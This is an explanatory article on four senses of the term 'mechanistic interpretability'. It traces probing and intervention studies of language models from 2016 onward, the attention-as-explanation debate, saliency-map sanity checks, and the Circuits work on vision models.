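# Four Senses of "Mechanistic Interpretability": Technical and Cultural Definitions

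## Looking inside neural networks: basic terms and the four senses

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to understand neural networks from the inside. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers rather than from rules that a programmer wrote, so its source code explains very little about why it produces a particular output. Researchers in the field study those numbers and the calculations that use them. Interpretability is the broader term for any attempt to explain what a machine-learning model has learned and why it behaves as it does, including methods that don't examine the model's internal workings.

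People disagree about what "mechanistic interpretability" covers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, October 2024) distinguishes four uses of the term, some technical and some social. Telling them apart requires some basic vocabulary.

### One sentence through a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", because the verb must agree with the plural subject, "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced how this prediction arises in Pythia-1B, a small model from an open family designed for research. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) covers the same point of grammar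 in models ranging from 124 million weights in 12 layers to 32 billion weights in 64 layers.

Weights are the numbers that training sets, and Pythia-1B has about a billion of them. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model puts more probability on whatever came next in the training text. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that the model computes for a particular input, so they change with every new sentence. Weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

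The model first splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. Our example has five tokens: "The", "keys", "to", "the" and "cabinet". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes the same steps in the smaller Pythia-70M, whose vocabulary holds 50,304 tokens; "The" is number 510. The model then looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. In Pythia-1B the list has 2,048 entries.

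The five vectors pass through 16 layers. Each layer computes two updates for every token and adds them to what is already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes one token at a time. It contains simple units called neurons, each of which produces a single number. Pythia-1B has 8,192 neurons in each layer.

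Attention is the only step at which information moves between tokens, and it moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer of Pythia-1B has eight attention heads that do this in parallel. At "cabinet", a head computes a query vector. For "cabinet" and each token before it, the head also computes a key vector (unrelated to the word "keys") and a value vector. The head compares the query with every key vector, converts the results into proportions that add up to 1, and sums the value vectors in those proportions. If the proportion for the second token, "keys", is high, most of what the head adds at "cabinet" comes from that token.

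After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at "cabinet" with a vector for every token in the vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. So the information that "keys" is plural has to move from the second token to the fifth by the end of the last layer. According to Yao and colleagues, any mechanism for the task must at least register the subject's number, carry it to the final position, and favour the matching verb form there.

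### Three kinds of evidence

Behavioural evidence comes only from a model's inputs and outputs. Yao and colleagues gave Pythia-1B 192 pairs of sentence openings like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They counted a pair as correct only if the model favoured a singular verb after the first and a plural verb after the second. The model got 94.8% of the pairs right, and the failures occurred where the two nouns differed in number, as "keys" and "cabinet" do.

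That is a fair measure of whether the model gets agreement right, but it doesn't show how. A copy of the model from step 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps scored 99.0%, and its agreement depended almost entirely on two attention heads in the last layer. In the finished model, agreement depends mainly on a different head, two layers earlier.

Correlational evidence relates activations to some property of the input, and the usual tool is a probe. Belinkov (2021) describes the method in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers run many sentences through a model without changing its weights, record the activations at one place, label each sentence for the property of interest, and train a small separate classifier to predict the label from the activations. In our example, a linear probe would multiply each of the 2,048 numbers at "cabinet" by a learned coefficient, add up the results, and output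 "plural" if the total passed a threshold. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, then those activations contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes on Pythia-1B at 19 points in its training, for properties such as part of speech, and also used a probe for subject–verb agreement.

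Researchers get causal evidence from an intervention, in which they change an activation or a weight and see how the output changes. Yao and colleagues used two kinds. In activation patching, they ran the model on one sentence of a pair but replaced a chosen activation with its value from the other sentence. In the other kind, they replaced the activation with its average over many sentences. They measured the effect on the difference in log probability between the right verb and the wrong one, which averaged 3.48 in the unmodified model.

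Patching a single head at the final position, head 7 of layer 13 (counting from zero), moved that figure to −1.25, so on average the model favoured the verb that suited the other sentence. A complete reversal would have been −3.48, so patching this one head out of 128 produced 68% of the change needed. Replacing the head's output with its average instead reduced the figure by 67%, to 1.15. The head accounts for most of the effect, but not all of it, and a head in layer 15 is a weaker second route.

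Interventions can also reveal structure that the outputs give little reason to expect. Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the marks of plurality from the activations of plural subjects in Pythia-70M, and the model produced singular verbs. The corresponding marks of singularity had less effect. The researchers infer that the model marks plurals and leaves singulars unmarked. Yao and colleagues found a consistent pattern in Pythia-1B, where the important neurons at the subject are highly active on plural nouns but about as active on singular nouns as on words that are not nouns.

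A successful probe is not causal evidence. The probe is a separate classifier that researchers train after the model, so its accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information. Later steps of the model may not use that information, and the output may depend on something else.

An appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three intermediate values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the second value. A probe can read i + j from the first value without error, but changing that value would not change the output.

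The gap also appears outside toy cases. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though a probe recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into features and removed them in groups. Removing features that both the probe and the model's output relied on flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and confirming them by other means, such as interventions.

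A probe can, however, be the first half of a causal study. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, worked with BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. They used sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". A series of linear probes gave them eight directions, among the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, that separate singular subjects from plural ones. They then altered the activations along those directions:

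new activation = old activation − α × (its component along the eight directions)

With α = 1 the component disappears. With α above 2 it points the other way and is larger than before, which should encode the opposite grammatical number. Before the change, 91.7% of BERT's verbs were correct. With α = 5 at every position in layer 8, 84.6% were wrong, so in this case the model did use the information the probes had found. The same change at the subject's position alone lowered accuracy only to 57.5%, so by that layer the information had spread to other words.

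Interventions need care too. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M that pushed the model strongly towards plural verbs whenever they set it by hand, on sentences like "The dogs that the cat sees". When they measured the same feature in ordinary runs, its strength followed the grammatical number of "cat", not "dogs". The feature could change the verb, but the model did not normally use it to match the verb to its subject.

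### Four senses of one term

The natural language processing (NLP) interpretability community consists of researchers who study how language models work and have close ties to the ACL computational linguistics conferences and the BlackboxNLP workshop. The mechanistic interpretability community consists of researchers who entered the field through the Circuits work at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, or through forums and training programmes on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend.

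The four senses that Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish are these:

1. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability means understanding a neural network through the causal mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs.
2. In the broad technical sense, it means any research that describes a model's internals, whether or not it makes a causal claim.
3. In the narrow cultural sense, it means any research that comes from the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever its method.
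4. In the broad cultural sense, it means any interpretability research on AI, especially on language models.

Suppose a physics graduate joins MATS, an alignment programme through which many people from outside machine learning enter the field. Her first paper reports a probe that reads whether the subject is singular or plural from Pythia-1B's activations at the word "cabinet", almost without error. She makes no interventions. Does the paper count as mechanistic interpretability?

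Her paper is not mechanistic interpretability in the narrow technical sense, because she has shown only that the information is present. The definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result, since it requires causal claims and generally excludes probing on its own. The paper qualifies in the broad technical sense because it studies activations, which are internals. It also qualifies in the narrow cultural sense, because Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to a community by its lead authors' background and networks, and hers come from an alignment programme. It qualifies in the broad cultural sense because it is interpretability research on a language model.

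If a doctoral student from the BlackboxNLP circle had written the same paper instead, it would no longer count in the narrow cultural sense, even though its methods and results would be the same. If that student then patched the activations and found that the verb flipped, the paper would meet the narrow technical definition but still not the narrow cultural one. A paper by a MATS scholar that only compared a model's inputs and outputs would count in both cultural senses but in neither technical sense.

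The label "mechanistic" on a paper may describe its claim, its object of study or its authors. A reader who takes the word in the narrow technical sense will assume that the finding rests on an intervention, and may also assume that changing the activation in question would change what the model does. Neither assumption is safe if the author meant only that the paper looks at activations or came out of a particular programme. The methods section is a better guide than the title to whether the paper reports an intervention.

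## How language models were studied before the term, 2016 to 2021

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) used probes and interventions on language models for several years before anyone called such work mechanistic interpretability. Looking inside networks is an even older practice. Barez and colleagues mention a 1991 study in which Jeffrey Elman tracked the activations of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) also identifies precedents from before the deep learning revival.

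Saphra and Wiegreffe date the focused study of linguistic structure in neural models to 2016. Most of the early papers dealt with recurrent networks, especially long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM processes one word at a time and carries forward a fixed-size set of numbers, whereas a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token. When an LSTM reaches the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are", those numbers must contain whatever it has retained about "keys". In 2016 Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg tested LSTMs on sentences like this, and subject–verb agreement became a standard test of grammar in language models.

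The work soon had its own venues. The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in October 2018 at EMNLP, one of the two leading NLP conferences. According to *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), it received 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. In 2020 ACL, the other leading conference, introduced a track called "Interpretation and Analysis of Models for NLP", later known as "Interpretability and Analysis". In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted 90 papers of this type at the two conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that had existed since 2020.

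### Agreement inside an LSTM

Some of this early work was already causal. In *Under the Hood*, presented at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units each. They trained probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict from the activations whether the main verb should be singular or plural. When the model later chose the wrong verb form, the probes were often less accurate from the subject onwards, even before any distracting noun had appeared. This suggested that the model had stored the subject's number badly from the start.

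They tested the idea with an intervention. They stopped the model just after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct answer, and moved the activations slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error. Then they ran the model on the rest of the sentence. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unmodified model gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". With the correction, "suggests" had the higher probability.

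On a set of only 41 difficult sentences, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, a gain of about three sentences. On 369 nonsense variants, which kept the grammar but replaced the words, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, or about 18 sentences. The researchers needed the right answer to make each correction, so this was not a practical way to improve a language model. But the gains suggest that the probes relied on activations the model used to predict the verb, because moving unused activations should have had no effect on it.

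In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues set each of the same LSTM's 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured its accuracy on subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy". With unit 776 at zero, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between subject and verb fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, about chance. With unit 988 at zero, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun in between, such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. No other unit had such a consistent effect on sentences where the two nouns differed in number.

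The next step was to work out how these two units kept the subject's number past the second noun. Each unit of an LSTM has a memory, which changes at every word:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate value

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1. To carry the grammatical number of "boys" past "car", a unit needs a forget gate near 1, which keeps the old memory, and an input gate near 0, which blocks the new noun. Lakretz and colleagues found close to this pattern in units 776 and 988. They also found a third unit, 1150, whose activity stays high from the subject to the verb and drops right after it. Its connections to the other two units push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0.

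The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the other two. Setting it alone to zero did not have as large an effect. The researchers showed that agreement accuracy fell when they removed a group of syntax-tracking units, and they inferred unit 1150's role from its activity and connection weights. The account also covers only long-distance agreement. When the subject and verb are close together, no single unit matters much, and ten other units track the number of the latest noun.

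Even so, the study explains a behaviour through internal causes and supports its central claim with interventions. Lakretz and colleagues wrote that the field had "no mechanistic understanding" of how LSTMs handle agreement, and they set out to provide one. Their paper appeared in March 2019, a year before the first public use of "mechanistic interpretability". It fits the narrow technical sense of the term well, but not the narrow cultural sense, because the community it refers to did not yet exist.

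### Why an accurate probe can mislead

Most studies of the period stopped at probing. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers between 2016 and 2019 built a large catalogue of the information present in activations. Part of speech was a common entry, and it is an example of how probing can go wrong.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a recurrent language model then in wide use. They took ELMo's vector for each word in nearly 40,000 sentences and trained a linear probe to choose the word's part of speech from 45 tags. The probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each tag and picks the tag with the highest sum. It was 97.2% accurate.

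A probe's high accuracy at predicting parts of speech from ELMo's vectors does not show that ELMo represents them, because many words nearly always have the same tag. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe could memorise that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe scored 96.3% on vectors from a network whose recurrent layer had not been trained, compared with 96.6% on the second layer of the trained ELMo.

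Their remedy was the control task, a task that a probe can solve only by memorising words. To build one for parts of speech, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabels all the sentences accordingly. "Walk" might become an adjective, and it then counts as an adjective wherever it occurs. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe has to learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then define:

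selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did marginally better on the real task, at 97.3%, but it scored 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A probe that can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary is poor evidence about the model. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task only to 97.2%. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not help.

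The choice of measure can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be slightly more accurate because individual words are easier to recognise there, in which case we can learn little about grammar from the difference in accuracy.

Low selectivity on a control task is a warning that a probe could have memorised its answers, but it doesn't prove that it did. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains labels by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective.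 The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that random labels cannot correspond to anything in the activations. That assumption is doubtful because a control label depends entirely on the word's identity, and activations do contain information about that.

### Removing a property from BERT

Selectivity helps establish what the activations contain, but not whether the model uses that information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by deleting a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT could still predict words.

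To delete the property, the researchers train a linear probe for it and remove the directions the probe relies on, as Hao and Linzen's formula does when α = 1. They then train a new probe on what remains and repeat until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.

Any large deletion might do damage, whatever it removes, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions as a control. In the first set of results, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy is very high before any deletion. All figures are percentages.

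| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, unmodified | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.34 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |

Part of speech clearly matters, since removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than five. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its original training, accuracy fell mainly on function words. It dropped from 82.29% to 16.64% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.91% to 34.26% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

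A probe correctly identified whether a word started a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet deleting this information did no harm. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion. Six is a small sample, so the phrase-start result is stronger evidence than the correlation.

Elazar and colleagues made these deletions at BERT's last layer, just before it predicts a word. When they deleted information about where phrases start from the middle layers, with the words hidden, prediction got somewhat worse. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

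The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing. Elazar and colleagues conclude that this information is important for predicting words. Removing it lowered accuracy to 7.05%, but this meant deleting 738 of 768 directions, and deleting 738 random directions was enough to lower accuracy to 12.31%.

The method has two limits, both of which the researchers acknowledge. It removes only information that a linear probe can read, so a property may survive in some other form. It may also remove information that merely tends to occur with the property. To check for the second problem, they gave the model back the correct part-of-speech tags and retrained its output step, and accuracy recovered to 97.26%. This suggests that little else was lost, though retraining might also have repaired unrelated damage.

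### Is attention explanation?

Researchers had a parallel argument about attention. Many models of the late 2010s placed a single attention layer on top of an LSTM and based their predictions on the attention-weighted sum of the LSTM's word vectors. Researchers often displayed the attention weights as a heat map over the text and treated the brightest words as the reason for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explained a model's predictions, it should broadly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and a very different pattern of attention should lead to a different prediction.

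They tested the first by ranking words by attention and comparing that ranking with two others, one based on gradients (how sensitive the output is to each word) and one based on deleting each word in turn. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, average agreement for film reviews was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. For posts about baseball and hockey, it was close to 0.1. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, agreement with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

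For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained model fixed and searched for the attention pattern that differed most from the original while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, which included the phrase "what a waste of time", the model's attention was on "waste". They found a pattern that put the weight on "was" instead and gave the same prediction. They explain that an LSTM's vector for one word may already contain information about all the others, so the information the model uses need not come from the highlighted word. There were exceptions, such as when a model had identified diabetes from a patient's hospital notes. In those cases a few words carried most of the evidence, and moving attention away from them did change the output.

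Six months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Sarah Wiegreffe, who later co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, and Pinter accepted the results on rankings but objected to the search for alternative patterns. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas in a real model the attention layer has to compute them. The film reviews in the data averaged 179 words, and the output was a single number. With that much freedom, it is not surprising that another set of weights gives the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could offer one explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one.

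Their first experiment fixed attention so that every word got equal weight. On the two news tasks, this barely changed the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), which fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. The models hardly needed attention for those tasks, so the results could not show anything about it. On the diabetes task, the score fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

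Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search, training complete models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. The search succeeded. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.906, level with the original, with a substantially different attention pattern. But the patterns were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and they were usually less useful than the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested usefulness by imposing various attention weights on a simple network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to differ.

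The original attention weights carry information about which words matter, and another network can use that information. But a second model can reach the same predictions with different attention, so a heat map should not be treated as the true account of how a prediction came about. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed the remaining disagreement to the word "explanation", which can mean a plausible account that makes sense to a person or a faithful account of what the model did. They thought alternative attention patterns were a serious problem only for claims of faithfulness.

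The finding may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention patterns for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### What later researchers inherited

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that mechanistic interpretability later repeated the NLP community's debates, including the one over correlation and causation. The dates support their argument. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used an intervention to check a probe, and in 2019, NLP researchers disputed whether attention faithfully reflected a model's own workings. The Circuits researchers did not turn from vision to language until 2021. By then, NLP researchers had also developed causal mediation analysis and interchange interventions, the precursors of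 activation patching.

The older community had not settled the matter. Its critics were writing because so many papers inferred too much from probes and heat maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many early studies of individual neurons used interventions to check their findings, but that few methods were causal by design. A newcomer in 2021 could have found in this literature a set of known mistakes and tests for catching some of them.

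The models in these studies are long out of date, and the exact figures do not apply to current ones, but researchers still use probing routinely. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has a section on it, with separate discussions of control tasks, probe complexity and amnesic probing.

Researchers have also used control tasks to test for problems other than word memorisation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether patching with a given activation will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might do well just by recognising the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the success and failure labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for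 Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.

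## Coined for circuits in vision models, 2018 to 2021

The term "mechanistic interpretability" came out of an argument about image models, while NLP researchers were arguing about probes and attention. Vision was then at the centre of machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a count of papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, in which over three times as many referred to the computer vision conference CVPR as to any of the ACL conferences. In vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which show the parts of an input that most affect the output.

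Chris Olah, who worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, coined the term to set his research apart from saliency maps. In two posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, he recalled that many of his colleagues at Google Brain were deeply sceptical of these maps. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted such sceptics to see that his work was quite different and to give it a second look. When he started OpenAI's interpretability team, he used the new term for its goal of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms.

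### How a saliency map works

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and scores each possible label, such as "junco", a small bird. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) traces the need to explain these scores to AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet object-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. AlexNet's many layers were hard to follow, and its input pixels mean very little on their own.

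The simplest saliency map uses the gradient:

importance of a pixel = ∂(score for the label) / ∂(value of the pixel)

A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes and the others stay the same. If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 raises the "junco" score by 0.02, the gradient is 2. Training already uses an algorithm to compute how the output changes with each weight. The same algorithm works for pixels, so one backward pass through the network gives every pixel's gradient. The researcher then draws a picture in which the pixels with the largest gradients are brightest.

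Plain gradient maps are often noisy, and they can miss something important because a score that has levelled off no longer responds to small changes in the input. By 2018 researchers had several variants meant to fix these problems, and they often chose between them by judging which pictures looked most sensible.

### Maps that ignore the model

Evidence for the sceptics soon came from Google Brain itself. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued from the fact that a network's weights contain everything it has learned. If a map stays the same when random numbers replace those weights, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

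Their main test used Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. It is a convolutional network, meaning its layers apply the same small grids of weights at every position in the image. The researchers randomised the weights one block at a time, starting at the output and working back in 17 steps until no learned weights were left. After each step they made new maps and compared them with the originals, for example by ranking the pixels in each map by importance and correlating the rankings.

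| Method | How it differs from the plain gradient | Result of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, not at the pixels | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | Signed ranking disappears, but the bird is still visible |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients for versions of the image from blank to full strength, then multiplies by the pixel's value | Signed ranking disappears, but the bird is still visible |
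| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network | No change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | No change |

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained smaller networks on images of handwritten digits after shuffling all the labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a network trained this way, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. Integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake the result for a legitimate explanation.

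They compared the failed maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using a trained model. The two looked strikingly similar. To see why, they analyzed a tiny network that applies one 3 × 3 grid of weights across an image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. For a given grid, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine results around it were positive. Across a plain patch of sky, that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the weights are random.

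This test can reject a map, but passing it doesn't prove that a map is right. Its verdicts on particular methods are also open to dispute, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the data. The paper's modified tests used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. This weakens the 2018 ranking of methods, but not the warning against judging maps by eye. Researchers still use the original procedure, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to maps from a newer kind of image model.

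*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) gives Olah's more basic reason for studying a network's weights instead of saliency maps. Even an accurate saliency map describes the network only near one input, and there are too many possible images to cover one by one. The weights are a finite description of what the network does with every possible image.

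### Features, circuits and universality

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe place the first public use of "mechanistic interpretability" in this thread. The wording in *Zoom In* is slightly different. According to its author contributions note, Olah began trying in 2018 to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

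Most of the work concerned InceptionV1, an older image classifier. It has around 10,000 neurons, which Distill's introduction to the thread considers few enough for a group to go through one at a time. The essay makes three claims about such networks:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and often it is just one neuron. Researchers can study and understand features rigorously.
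2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

Their best evidence for the first claim was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. The researchers generated images that made these neurons as active as possible, and these images contained curves. So did the photographs that activated the neurons most strongly and the artificial drawings that activated them. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle became active. They also examined the weights leading into these neurons and the later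 neurons that used their output.

Other neurons respond to several things with no obvious connection. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle. In his 2020 CVPR talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with the best coverage in the early layers.

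The third claim had the least support, and Olah and colleagues described their evidence for it as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four different network designs, along with neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, but these are simple features from early layers. Showing that circuits are also universal would require finding matching features across several layers of different models, connected by the same pattern of weights.

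### Reading a car detector from its weights

One neuron in the middle-to-late layers of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Olah and colleagues explain it in terms of neurons in earlier layers that respond to windows and wheels.

A researcher first has to work out what those earlier neurons respond to, because a weight between two neurons means little until both have been interpreted. The team usually did this by looking at generated images and photographs that activated the neuron, rather than by reading the weights.

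The next step is to look at how the car neuron combines its inputs. Leaving out a constant, the calculation is:

activation = max(0, sum of weight × earlier activation)

The sum runs over all the earlier neurons and a small grid of nearby positions, so each earlier neuron has its own grid of weights. In the wheel neuron's grid, a positive weight means that a wheel at that position makes the car neuron more active, and a negative weight means that a wheel there makes it less active.

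The researchers could read from the grids that the car neuron responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a window at the top and a wheel at the bottom each have a weight of +1, while a window at the bottom and a wheel at the top each have −1. If each detector has an activation of 1, an upright car adds 2 to the sum, and an upside-down car subtracts 2. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), a later article by Chelsea Voss and colleagues in the same thread, shows this arrangement by generating an image for the combined weights at each position in the grid. The images show window-like shapes above wheel-like ones.

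In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, rather than keeping a neuron just for cars. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still separate the two features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Superposition also makes weights much harder to read, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a more recent article from Anthropic's successor to the Circuits thread, still calls reading a network like a program an "ambitious hope" and treats superposition as a central difficulty.

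The weights are the evidence that the car neuron combines windows above with wheels below. They are better evidence than a correlation because a weight determines how much one neuron directly contributes to another. But they don't show how much the car neuron affects the final label, and Olah and colleagues did not report switching it off to find out.

The weights in these diagrams are also partly approximations. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through a narrow intermediate layer, so the researchers multiplied the weights on either side and ignored the step between them that sets negative values to zero. *Visualizing Weights* includes a case where this method fails. Some neurons that detect object boundaries are excited by fine patterns in one context and inhibited by them in another. The two effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so there appears to be no connection. The researchers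 also mostly left out a long tail of small weights, and they did not know how much of the explanation those weights might contain.

The team did test its reading of some other circuits with interventions. In his 2020 talk, Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. In a more demanding test of the curve detectors, the researchers wrote a small program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers of a new network, following the algorithm they thought they had found. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the artificial curve neurons behaved approximately like the natural ones across a range of angles and radii. This is good evidence that the algorithm can detect curves, though the researchers may have missed some details, since the match was only approximate.

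### What was new in 2020

Feature visualisation generates an image to show what a neuron responds to. A researcher starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make the neuron more active. The technique was not new, and Olah's talk credits work going back to 2009. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) describes a line of research at Google that produced the psychedelic DeepDream pictures in 2015 and images for individual neurons two years later.

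David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues had a similar aim when they introduced network dissection in 2017. They ran networks on images in which people had outlined and labelled objects, parts and textures. If the regions where a neuron was most active overlapped well enough with the outlines of lamps, they labelled the neuron "lamp".

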